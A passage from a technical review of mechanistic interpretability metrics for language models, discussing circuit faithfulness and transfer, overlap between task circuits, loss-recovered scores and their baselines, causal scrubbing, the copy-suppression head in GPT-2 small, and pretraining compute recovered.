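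The tool also affected which behaviours were included. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections at this level of detail, too many for the tool to search, so a faster method first cut them to 3,000. For induction, the copying of a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, about 16,000 connections had to be kept to include a faithful circuit, so *MechRL* left it out. Copying is very common in ordinary text, so induction could count for more than several of the listed behaviours in a fraction weighted by frequency.

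Marks and colleagues used automatic clustering to take behaviours from raw text, which changes the sampling frame because nobody has to think of a task first. But their filters still excluded many tokens, and most of the resulting circuits went unchecked.

Searches that take little compute would be most useful for estimating the fraction if researchers ran them on behaviours sampled with known probabilities and reported every failure. Once trained, the *MechRL* program needs about 2,500 runs of the model per behaviour, whereas ACDC needs about 3,400 to 20,000, so a sample of several hundred behaviours is feasible on a small model. Someone would still have to interpret each circuit, and a failed search would not prove that no explanation exists.

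### What case studies can establish

Most circuit papers try to explain one behaviour, and their results do not depend on how typical that behaviour is. A single well-tested circuit shows that people can understand some of what happens inside a language model, so the fraction understood is above zero.

Case studies also give researchers known answers for checking new tools. For six of the seven behaviours that *MechRL* held back for testing, earlier researchers had identified the circuit components by hand, and the program's circuits contained 42 of those 44 components. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) likewise values simplified tasks as controlled testbeds, but warns that what researchers learn from them may not transfer to realistic settings. Tests on known circuits also cover only the kind of behaviour that earlier methods could already handle.

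Models can reuse the same mechanism across many tasks, so a short list of circuits could cover a good deal of their behaviour. Suppose a circuit's own task makes up 0.1% of a model's predictions. Explaining that task perfectly adds 0.1 percentage points to the understood share. But if the same mechanism contributes to 20% of all predictions and accounts for a quarter of what happens in each, explaining it adds 5 points.

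There is some evidence that different tasks reuse the same circuit components. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 medium with the circuit for a task in which the model names the colour of one object from a list. The two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads and worked in largely the same way. The researchers chose the second task because it seemed to require similar steps, so 78% is not an estimate of the overlap between two arbitrary tasks.

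Two tasks can also share components without sharing an algorithm, so explaining one may not explain the other. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, indirect objects and school science questions, from five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. They set each circuit's components to zero and measured the effect on every task. With one common circuit-finding method, removing a task's own circuit reduced that task's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. Even unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions, had heavily overlapping circuits.

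Li and Subramani got a different result when they built circuits from finer units, individual MLP neurons. Removing a task's own circuit did 27 to 29 points more damage than removing another task's. But the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example. The circuits were specific to their tasks, but shared too little across examples for a single explanation to cover much of them.

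In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Three were attention heads with general roles, including one that mainly attended to the marker at the start of the text. The other 14 were whole MLP layers, and Li and Subramani left analysing their function to future work.

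## How much of a task one published circuit covers

Suppose a published circuit is 90% faithful on a task that makes up 1% of a model's predictions. Adding 0.9 percentage points to the understood share assumes that the circuit works equally well on every input that belongs to the task, that someone understands the whole mechanism behind the score, and that the total does not already include the same predictions or components under another circuit. Experiments on real circuits give reasons to doubt all three assumptions.

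### Early tests on six circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) sets out three conditions for an ideal circuit. The circuit should perform as well as the full model, removing it should leave nothing relevant to the task in the rest of the model, and it should contain no unnecessary connections. The paper turns each condition into a statistical test, which a circuit passes unless the data give strong evidence that it violates the condition.

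The tests covered six circuits. Two came from small transformers built by compiling a known program, and these fitted the conditions well. The other four came from trained models. The circuit for induction passed two of the three tests, and a circuit that completes Python documentation passed only the test for unnecessary connections. The indirect-object circuit and the circuit for choosing a later year, both from GPT-2 small, passed none. About 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the later-year circuit, could be removed without any loss of faithfulness.

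A circuit overstates how much of the network a task uses if it includes unnecessary connections, and understates it if relevant information lies outside the circuit. But the tests are strict. The comparison with the full model counts how often each one does better and ignores the margin, so a circuit that scored very slightly lower on every prompt would fail. The indirect-object and later-year circuits were also more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The failures therefore show that these circuits are imperfect, but not how much of the task they miss. Shi and colleagues tested each circuit only on the original kind of prompt for its task, so their results do not show whether it works on other versions of the task.

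### Other versions of the same task

Rai and colleagues tested this with 32 variants of four tasks: identifying indirect objects, recalling which object is in which box, adding numbers, and completing a repeated sequence. Each variant kept the rule linking the prompt to the answer but changed the complexity, wording or vocabulary. In the indirect-object task, for example, they added a third person, made the sentence passive, or replaced "Mary" and "John" with "Person X" and "Person Y". In the box task, they listed eight objects and varied which one the prompt asked for.

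They extracted a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts, keeping 5% of the model's connections, and tested it on 200 others. The models were GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each used only on tasks it could do reasonably well. They then took pairs of variants that differed in one respect and ran each variant's circuit on the other's test prompts. They counted a transfer as a failure if the other variant's circuit scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than they would expect from resampling the test prompts.

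| Task | Pairs of variants | Transferred both ways | Transferred one way | Transferred neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions, but that total mostly reflects the box task. Every sequence-completion pair transferred both ways, while only one in seven indirect-object pairs did.

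One of the largest failures was in Qwen on the box task. On prompts about the eighth of the eight objects, the circuit for the first object scored 0.27, while the circuit for the eighth scored 0.93. Rai and colleagues describe this as one circuit falling from 0.93 to 0.27, but in their full results the first-object circuit scored 0.80 on its own prompts, so it fell from 0.80 to 0.27.

The same results show how much the choice of prompts can affect a circuit's contribution to U. If all eight positions were equally common, and scores above 1 counted as 1, the first-object circuit would average 0.70 across the positions and the eighth-object circuit 0.94. Both circuits are for the same task in the same model and have the same number of connections.

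Counting failures makes some of these differences look larger than they are. The eighth-object circuit counts as failing on prompts about the third object, although its score of 0.96 was closer to the full model than the third-object circuit's 1.08. Seven pairs are counted as transferring in neither direction, and this failure is half of the evidence for one of them. A weighted average should therefore use the scores themselves rather than the number of failures.

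The change from names to letters is more convincing, because transfer failed both ways in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on names scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letters' own circuit. The circuit found on letters scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names' own circuit. Crediting a circuit found on names with the whole task of identifying indirect objects therefore assumes a transfer that failed here.

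One-way transfer is harder to interpret, because one variant's mechanism may include the other's or the two may only partly overlap. The allowance for noise covers only the choice of test prompts, not how much a circuit might change if researchers extracted it again from new examples. Because Rai and colleagues designed the variants to differ, the 32% that transferred both ways is not an estimate of how often a circuit would transfer between two ordinary examples of a task.

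### One circuit can contain several mechanisms

A circuit can also score well on all of a task's inputs because it combines the mechanisms for different inputs. The circuit described earlier, which Rai and colleagues extracted from mixed addition and box prompts, matched a dedicated circuit on addition. It scored 0.70 on boxes, where a dedicated circuit scored 0.60.

Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% appeared in both dedicated circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 2% in neither. Across all the mixtures, models and search methods, 88–99% of a mixed circuit's connections appeared in at least one of the two dedicated circuits. So the search had mostly combined parts of the dedicated circuits rather than finding a more general mechanism for both tasks.

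In GPT-2 small, a circuit for sequence completion scored −0.47 on indirect objects, but a circuit derived from an equal mixture of examples from the two tasks scored 0.63 on both. Even when only 30% of the examples were indirect-object prompts, the mixed circuit was 88% as faithful on them as a dedicated circuit. Circuits of this size have plenty of room for several mechanisms, since 5% of Llama's roughly one million connections is about 50,000.

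With a cruder search method, two of nine mixtures did not show this effect. In one, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on boxes, so the search had effectively found a circuit for addition alone.

A mixed circuit can count for both tasks if "understood" means that someone has located the parts that reproduce the model's answers, but if it means that someone has described the algorithm, the circuit should count only for the inputs whose mechanism has been described. Suppose a circuit is 90% faithful on a task and contains three mechanisms, which handle 60%, 30% and 10% of the inputs. A researcher who has described only the most common mechanism should score the task at 0.54 (0.9 × 0.6) rather than 0.9, even if the description is perfect.

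### Different circuits can share one mechanism

Circuits can also differ without differing in mechanism. The 75 copying circuits that Makou and colleagues extracted show why. In each prompt, the model reads five random words followed by a target word, ten unrelated words, and the same five words again. It then has to repeat the target. All the words in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands, or from a control sample in which common words appeared more often. The team extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models for each of these five conditions.

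The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Typical overlap was about 0.8 in the smallest model and below 0.4 in the largest. Two circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.01 to 0.03 more than two from different bands, so most of the variation came from the search. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three extractions from the same band, yet the three circuits did about equally well on one another's test prompts.

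To test whether the remaining differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. The added connections improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81–97% as much as on the condition they came from. The researchers also copied the model's internal activity at the last word of a prompt from one band into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activity at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

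These results mean little unless the method can detect separate mechanisms, so Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules and a cue that selected between them. Under one rule the model copied a word from the prompt, and under the other it gave a memorised answer. In six of the trained models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorised answers on MLP layers. The method distinguished the two rules in all six. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.21, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

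In a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement, circuits also transferred broadly between frequency bands (94–99%). One of the five models showed a reliable advantage on the band its circuits came from, but only by 1.9 percentage points.

The two studies are compatible. Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words were, while Rai and colleagues changed the form of the prompt, which is more likely to change how a model computes the answer. The results agree where the tasks are most alike. Sequence completion is also a form of copying, and its circuits transferred both ways in all nine pairs. Rai and colleagues also found that circuits from two halves of the same variant's prompts overlapped by only 0.58, compared with a median of 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction. Running a circuit on other inputs is therefore a better test than comparing lists of connections.

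Makou and colleagues also found a reason to discount some published scores. Many studies select particular connections for a circuit but keep every outgoing connection of the components involved when they test it, so the score partly reflects connections outside the circuit. For the connections common to all five conditions, keeping the extra connections raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

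Sheng and Fu (2026) show in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that comparisons between circuits can be fragile. They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared circuits from an ordinary model with circuits from a model that had 75% of its weights forced to zero during training.

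When they compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads from each model's circuit, the overlap was 0.67. But many heads had equal scores, and their program broke ties by taking the heads in numerical order, which favoured the same-numbered heads in both models. When they broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03, so whether the two models appeared to share a circuit depended on the tie-breaking rule. Groups of connections overlapped by 0.163, barely more than the 0.155 expected from random selection.

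The mechanisms may be the same even where the figures are low, because head numbering within a layer is arbitrary and separately trained models could perform the same computation in differently numbered heads. In one proof that Sheng and Fu examined closely, both models followed the same broad route from attention to the MLP layers but used different components. This is only one example, though it fits the results from copying.

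### Consistent circuits and specific circuits

A circuit that describes a task should be consistent, with most of its parts recurring across examples. It should also be specific, so that removing it damages that task more than others. Li and Subramani tested specificity by removing circuits, and also measured consistency. They found that higher consistency went with lower specificity.

For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the study kept the 10% of units with the largest estimated effect on the answer. The task's circuit was the set of units kept for at least half of the examples. The study did this with whole components and with individual MLP neurons, using two methods to estimate the effects.

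| | Attention heads and MLP layers | Individual MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 89% and 78% | 3.9% and 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7 and 5.4 percentage points | 29.4 and 26.8 percentage points |

*The two figures in each cell are for the two methods of estimating effects.*

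Part of the reason is that whole components are coarse units. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, including 26 MLP layers, so a circuit made of 10% of its components has about 23. With one of the two methods, MLP layers made up more than 90% of the circuits in the Gemma models. If two tasks' circuits each contained 22 of the 26 MLP layers, they would share at least 18, however different the tasks were.

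When Li and Subramani removed only the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's, they generally damaged other tasks at least as much as the first task, so these components were not specific to that task either. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25% on average.

Components can also recur across examples without being important to the task. Removing the recurring components for Boolean logic did little more harm than removing a random set of the same size. In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as those made of neurons, and only slightly more consistent.

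A component circuit tends to overstate the understood share because it includes general-purpose parts of the model whose role in the task researchers may not have described. Using a neuron circuit instead tends to understate the share, since it leaves out most of the neurons behind any one answer.

### Counting overlapping circuits once

If the population is a model's components, adding up the sizes of circuits counts the shared components more than once. For two circuits A and B with a Jaccard overlap of J,

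(|A| + |B|) / |A ∪ B| = 1 + J

where |A ∪ B| is the number of components in at least one of them. The component circuits that Li and Subramani found for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 with one method, so adding two typical circuits would overstate the number of components they cover by 56%. In Llama-3.2-3B, the 17 components shared by all six tasks would count 102 times.

Counting each component once avoids double counting, but the total is still only the number of components that appear in at least one circuit. This total can also rise when no new task has been explained. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components. If the circuits were the same size, combining them would cover 63% more components than either alone.

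Shared components cause less trouble when coverage is counted over predictions. If one mechanism explains two tasks, it should count for the predictions in both. Double counting happens when two circuits apply to the same predictions. Suppose a copying circuit applies to 10% of tokens and a circuit for names to 4%, with 3% falling under both. Together they apply to 11% of tokens, not 14%. Researchers also can't add the two circuits' scores on the shared tokens, because one circuit may act as a backup for the other. They would have to run the two together and measure how well the combination reproduces the model's output.

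Separate circuits for each part of a task can leave out components that the model needs to combine the parts. Sheng and Fu compared circuits for proofs that needed several logical rules with circuits for the individual rules. They called components that appeared only in the combined circuit "bridge" nodes. In the model with 75% of its weights at zero, removing these nodes after reinforcement learning reduced accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the individual rules stayed at 99.5% or higher.

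## Scoring an explanation by the loss it recovers

Most faithfulness scores apply to a single task and use a measure chosen for that task. Loss recovered can apply to any text, because a language model has a loss on every token it predicts. The score compares three losses:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − loss with the explanation) / (baseline loss − original loss)

Removing part of a model raises its average loss. The score is the fraction of that increase that disappears when the explanation replaces the removed part. A score of 0 means the explanation is no better than removal, and a score of 1 means the average loss returns to its original value. As with faithfulness, scores below 0 and above 1 are possible.

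### Three runs of the model

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) uses this score to test how well an SAE reproduces a layer's activity. The model runs on the same text three times, once unchanged, once with zeros in place of the activity the SAE was trained on, and once with the SAE's reconstruction in its place. If the average losses are 3.0, 5.0 and 3.2 nats respectively, the SAE recovers (5.0 − 3.2) / (5.0 − 3.0) = 90% of the loss.

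This remains a standard test. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies it to 1,000 passages of 128 tokens from The Pile that were not used to train the SAE, and still uses zeros as the baseline.

An SAE's reconstruction passes on whatever information the features carry, whether or not people can interpret them, so a score of 90% does not mean that anyone understands 90% of the layer. To score a human explanation, researchers have to replace the layer's activity with what the explanation predicts, for example by replacing an attention head with a short program that does what they think the head does.

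### How the baseline changes the score

An explanation looks better the more harm the baseline does. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) measured this harm for the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. It compared the usual replacements for a component's value with an "optimal" one, the constant that does the least harm on average. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much harm as zeros, 33.0% as much as the component's mean, and 17.7% as much as its value on another prompt drawn at random (resampling).

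The optimal constant is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about any of them. It is worthless as an explanation of the component, but it would score 89% (1 − 0.111) against a baseline of zeros. The table below gives the constant's score against each baseline, along with the score of a better explanation that does half as much harm as the constant. The table treats the medians as if they all came from one component.

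| Baseline | Score of the best constant | Score of an explanation that halves the remaining harm |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 89% | 94% |
| Value from a random prompt | 82% | 91% |
| Mean value | 67% | 84% |
| Value from a matched prompt with different names | 11% | 56% |
| Best constant | 0% | 50% |

The same explanation can therefore score 50% or 94% depending on the baseline, so a loss-recovered score means little unless its baseline is stated. These figures come from single components on a narrow task and could be quite different for a whole layer on ordinary text.

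Li and Janson attribute the differences to two effects of ablation. Replacing a component's activity deletes information that later components need. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, if a head's activity comes from a prompt about Alice while the rest of the model is processing one about Mary, later layers receive a contradictory mixture that may never have occurred in training. Every replacement that ignores the current prompt deletes the same information, so any harm beyond that of the best constant must come from spoofing. By this argument, the best constant is the fairest zero point for a score, though finding it requires an optimisation for each component and dataset.

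### Loss recovered and the faithfulness of circuits

The faithfulness formula given earlier becomes loss recovered if its performance measure, m, is the negative of the loss. The baseline is then the fully ablated model. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula in a benchmark that compares methods for finding circuits. Its m is the difference between the logits of two answers, one correct for the original prompt and the other for an altered version. The ablated parts take their values from the altered prompt.

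A circuit can score well because it performs the task well or because it behaves like the model, mistakes included. MIB measures these separately. It tests circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and plots faithfulness against size. The area under the curve measures performance. The area between the curve and 1, called the circuit-model distance, increases with any departure from the model's behaviour, so it is the more relevant measure of understanding.

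Circuits chosen at random had distances of about 0.7. The best distance was 0.02 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and 0.18 on a harder set of school science questions in Llama-3.1 8B. These averages give little weight to small circuits, the ones people might hope to understand. Circuits with under a tenth of the connections take up a tenth of the curve's width, so a method whose circuits recovered nothing below that size and everything above it would have a distance of at most 0.1.

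Circuit scores are also sensitive to choices that look minor. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the indirect-object circuit, which had scored 87% in the original study. Their scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%, depending on whether they ablated components or connections, whether they used averages or single prompts, and whether they treated positions in the text separately. They also compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

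The score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the right name leads the wrong one by 4 in the full model's output on one prompt and by 1 on another, while in the circuit's output it leads by 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the full model's gives 2 / 2.5 = 80%, but averaging the two prompts' percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they averaged the percentages instead.

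The replacement value also affects how much of the behaviour the circuit has to produce. Averages over similar sentences preserve the information that a name should come next, so the indirect-object circuit only has to select the right name. With zeros, it would also have to predict that a name comes next. That prediction must account for part of the model's reduction in loss on such a token, so 87% faithfulness on the choice of name does not mean that the circuit recovers 87% of the loss there.

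### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) sets out a stricter test than these circuit scores, which don't test hypotheses about what each component computes. A hypothesis about a mechanism implies that certain activations are interchangeable. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps that the hypothesis allows and measures the effect on the loss.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher thinks unit A checks the first number, unit B checks the second, unit D combines the results, and unit C does nothing useful. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so if the hypothesis is right, replacing A's activity on one input with its activity on the other should not raise the loss. C's activity can come from any input. The procedure starts at the output and works backwards, choosing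 at random among the inputs the hypothesis permits at each step, so a single run may combine activity from dozens of inputs. If the loss rises, some activations that the hypothesis treats as equivalent are not.

Redwood Research resamples activations to test whether a component carries relevant information while keeping its activity within the usual range. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a model that normally relies on one module but has a backup that takes over when the module's output is zero. Zeroing the module switches on the backup, so the module wrongly appears to do nothing. Replacing the module's output with its output on another input leaves the backup off and gives the model the wrong information, which reveals that the module mattered. This is a good reason to resample the parts that an explanation dismisses as irrelevant, but a weaker reason to use resampling as the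 baseline, where the extra harm to the model raises the explanation's score.

Redwood Research first applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. The hypothesis specified three attention heads that pass information to the output and what each one checks. It recovered 88% or 84% of the loss when it also described how some of the heads do their checks, and 72% when it described all of them. For this model, the 0% point was the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs, which makes the baseline loss high. If a classifier gives the right answer a probability of 99.97% and the two answers are equally common, shuffling raises its loss to about 4.1 nats. Giving each answer 50% regardless of the input would result in a loss of only 0.69 nats, for a score of 83%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the hypothesis, because errors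 add more loss when a model is confident. A model that kept its original confidence and was right 86% of the time would score 72%.

A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, used the method to refine an explanation step by step. The model had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. Its induction heads were thought to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. The test used only passages ending in tokens after which induction tends to help. On these passages, the model's loss was 0.160, and resampling the induction heads raised it to 0.213.

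In the textbook account, an induction head's query (what it looks for) comes from the current token, its key (what the query is compared with at each earlier position) comes from a head that attends to the previous token, and its value (what it copies) comes from the token at the matching position. This account recovered only 35% of the gap, giving a loss of about 0.194.

| Hypothesis | Query alone | Key alone | Value alone | All together |
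|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds all first-layer heads, with attention that ignores the current text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Uses a simple description of three of those heads for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

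The parts of the textbook account score much higher separately than together. Their separate scores average 73%, twice the score they get together. The last two rows also show why the highest-scoring explanation is not necessarily the best. The version that scored 91% left four heads unchanged and claimed little about what they do. The researchers preferred the version that scored 86%, which treats three of those heads as if they always attended to the current token.

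These figures apply to a tiny model on favourable text. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a debate published online in 2023, the participants considered replacing induction heads with a program that performs strict induction, using mean ablation as the baseline. One guessed the program would recover 10–20% of the loss, and another thought this fitted causal scrubbing results. Nobody in the debate had run that exact test.

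Causal scrubbing can also accept a false hypothesis. It cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and it may overstate a mechanism's effect if the hypothesis omits other parts of the model that counteract it. One of its developers later wrote in a comment on the original post, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", adding that scores of 20% or 50% were at least not obviously good enough. The developer proposed judging explanations by whether they help with another task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model.

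### One attention head across ordinary text

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) tried to explain what one attention head in GPT-2 small does across the whole range of text the model was trained on. The head, L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from 0), is one of the Negative Name Mover Heads in the indirect-object circuit, where it lowers the score of the right answer. McDougall and colleagues argue that this is a side effect of a more general role, which they call copy suppression.

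Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. Attention head L10H7 detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. The head's weights fit this account. For 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's score is among the ten it lowers most. For 96%, a model state that predicts a token matches that token more strongly than any other.

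To find out how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else it does. The head's output is a sum of vectors, one from each token it attends to, and they restricted this sum in two ways:

- **Output.** They reduced each vector to its effect on the score of the token it came from, and kept it only if it lowered that score. The head could then do nothing except suppress the tokens it attended to.
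- **Attention.** They kept the vectors only from the 5% of tokens in the passage that the model, at that point in its computation, considered most likely to come next. Averages replaced the rest.

They then compared the model's predictions with those of the original, using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 when they are identical. D_CSPA is the average divergence with both restrictions in place (CSPA stands for "copy suppression-preserving ablation"), and D_MA is the average divergence when a mean replaces the head's direct effect on the output. The share explained is

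1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

This equals loss recovered with divergence in place of loss, because the original model's divergence from itself is 0. The tests used OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data.

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Both restrictions | 76.9% |
| Output restriction only | 81.1% |
| Attention restriction only | 95.2% |
| Both, on the 1% of tokens where removing the head matters most | 88.1% |
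| Both, scored by the net change in loss | 82% |
| Both, scored by the absolute change in loss on each token | 45% |
| Attention recalculated from the predicted token alone | 25% |
| The same, with related words and fitted adjustments | 61% |

The gap between 82% and 45% comes from averaging. L10H7 makes the model's prediction worse on almost as many tokens as it improves. If the restricted head raises the loss by 0.1 on one token and lowers it by 0.1 on another, the net change is zero, although neither prediction matches the original. The absolute measure counts both differences, so it is the better test of whether an explanation reproduces the head. The net measure is closer to a test of whether the explanation reproduces the head's usefulness.

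The restriction behind the 95.2% for attention only rules out unlikely tokens. The head still uses its own attention weights for the tokens that remain, so the figure does not mean that McDougall and colleagues had explained 95.2% of how the head decides where to look. They say that they do not explain precisely when or how strongly copy suppression occurs.

In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues replaced those attention weights by recalculating the attention to each token using only the part of the model's internal state that predicts that token. This recovered 25%, even with no restriction on the head's output. In the 2023 debate, a participant who had supervised the project put the figure for this test at 30–40%. The score rose to 61% when the account also included related words, such as plurals and capitalised forms, and two fitted adjustments for every token in the vocabulary.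 GPT-2 small's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the adjustments add about 100,000 fitted numbers. The head uses about 98,000 weights to compute its attention, so this version is hard to count as a short explanation.

There is some evidence that the missing share is still copy suppression. The fitted version differed substantially from the original model in 57 of 6,000 test cases. In 39 of these, the head attended most to a capitalised word, which suggests that the account missed some cases of copying rather than an unrelated role.

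McDougall and colleagues also ran the main test on the other heads in the last three layers. L10H7 scored highest, but many of the others scored more than 50%, and few of those are thought to suppress copying. The restrictions evidently preserve much of what a head does, whatever its role. If we take 50% as the score of an unrelated head, L10H7's 76.9% is just over halfway from there to 100%.

Later scores of the same kind are hard to find. Since 2025, researchers have regularly measured loss recovered on ordinary text for SAEs, but those scores do not test a human account of what the features do. MIB scores circuits, but only on four types of task. The figure for L10H7 therefore remains unusual, and it covers only one head's direct effect in a small model. If GPT-2 small's 144 heads counted equally and no other head had been explained, L10H7 would add about half a percentage point to the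 understood share.

### High scores without understanding

A copy of the model, or a table listing its output for every possible input, would recover 100% of the loss but explain nothing. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) gives a version of this objection for SAEs. An SAE with unlimited features, only one active at a time, could reconstruct every state of the layer perfectly by giving each state its own feature, but this would reveal nothing about how the states relate. A score therefore needs to come with a measure of the explanation's size, such as the number of active features or the share of connections in a circuit. Even a small explanation may be hard for people to understand.

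Comparisons with random explanations give some protection against misleading scores. Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 copying circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100 of its random sets. SAEs have done less well on this kind of test. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs in which either the part that detects features or the part that rebuilds the activity was frozen at random values. They scored only modestly worse than ordinary SAEs at preserving the model's predictions. When the random directions used for rebuilding could move slightly during training, the SAEs matched ordinary ones and sometimes beat them. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the directions the model uses.

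SAEs with similar reconstruction or loss can also differ in how well they separate concepts. Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 SAEs and found that one design, the Matryoshka SAE, was slightly worse at reconstruction but much better at keeping separate concepts in separate features. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that SAEs trained to preserve the model's output had about the same loss as the SAEs they were compared with, but did notably worse on several tests of whether features correspond to distinct concepts. Karvonen and colleagues call good reconstruction with few active features "necessary but not sufficient", and this seems true of loss recovered in general.

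An average can also hide failures on particular inputs. Suppose a behaviour occurs on one token in 10,000 and reduces the loss there by 5 nats, which lowers the average loss by 0.0005 nats. In the earlier example, where removing the layer cost 2 nats, missing this behaviour would lower an explanation's score by only 0.025 percentage points. Miller and colleagues found large variation even within one narrow task. The indirect-object circuit came close to the model on average, but its scores on individual prompts varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. They recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

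Ablation can distort the score in either direction because it puts the model into states it did not encounter in training. The score is too high if this raises the loss in the baseline run, and too low if it raises the loss in the run with the explanation. Self-repair, in which later components compensate for the missing one, also affects the score by reducing the baseline loss.

Participants in the 2023 debate disagreed about how much of a low score to blame on clumsy ablations. One suggested that they caused some of the lost performance. For example, replacing a head with its mean changes the scale of the signal that later layers receive, and may disrupt heads that normally cancel each other out. Another participant replied that a simpler reason for the low score was that the account of the head was wrong in some important way. Retraining the rest of the model around the explanation could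 help settle the question, since a model that had adapted to the replacement should no longer be disrupted by it. But the retrained parts might also learn to compute what the explanation leaves out, which would inflate its score.

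## Converting recovered loss into training compute

Early in training, a language model learns the easiest regularities, such as which words are common and which tend to follow one another, and its loss falls steeply. It mostly learns facts, arithmetic and the structure of long passages later, and these lower the average loss much less because each helps on relatively few tokens. The percentage of loss recovered gives every hundredth of a nat equal weight, so an explanation can score highly by reproducing only what a much weaker model could do.

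In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued that GPT-2 small is already most of the way to GPT-4 on a scale that starts from mean ablation. Leo Gao of OpenAI made a similar point about the baseline of zeros in a comment on the work of Rajamanoharan and colleagues. He thought GPT-2 would probably recover 90% of GPT-4's loss, although it explains only a tiny fraction of what GPT-4 can do. Both figures were rough estimates.

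### From a loss to a share of compute

Gao suggested asking instead how much compute efficiency the model loses when an SAE's reconstruction replaces its activity. The resulting measure, pretraining compute recovered, takes four steps:

1. Run the model on held-out text with the explanation in place of the part it explains, and record the average loss.
2. Plot the original model's loss on the same text against the compute it had used at each stage of its training.
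3. Find the point on this curve where the original had the same loss as the explained version.
4. Divide the compute used up to that point by the total.

The calculation uses the original model's own training as its scale, so it avoids the choice of an ablated baseline, which can move a single explanation's loss-recovered score from 50% to 94%.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes the measure slightly differently, as the relative compute needed to train a language model to a comparable loss. That model could be a smaller one trained from scratch. The minimum compute needed to reach a given loss can't exceed what the original model had used when it reached that loss, so this version gives the same score or a lower one. The two scores could differ noticeably, because developers usually lower the loss by reducing the learning rate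 towards the end of training, and a half-finished run hasn't reached that stage.

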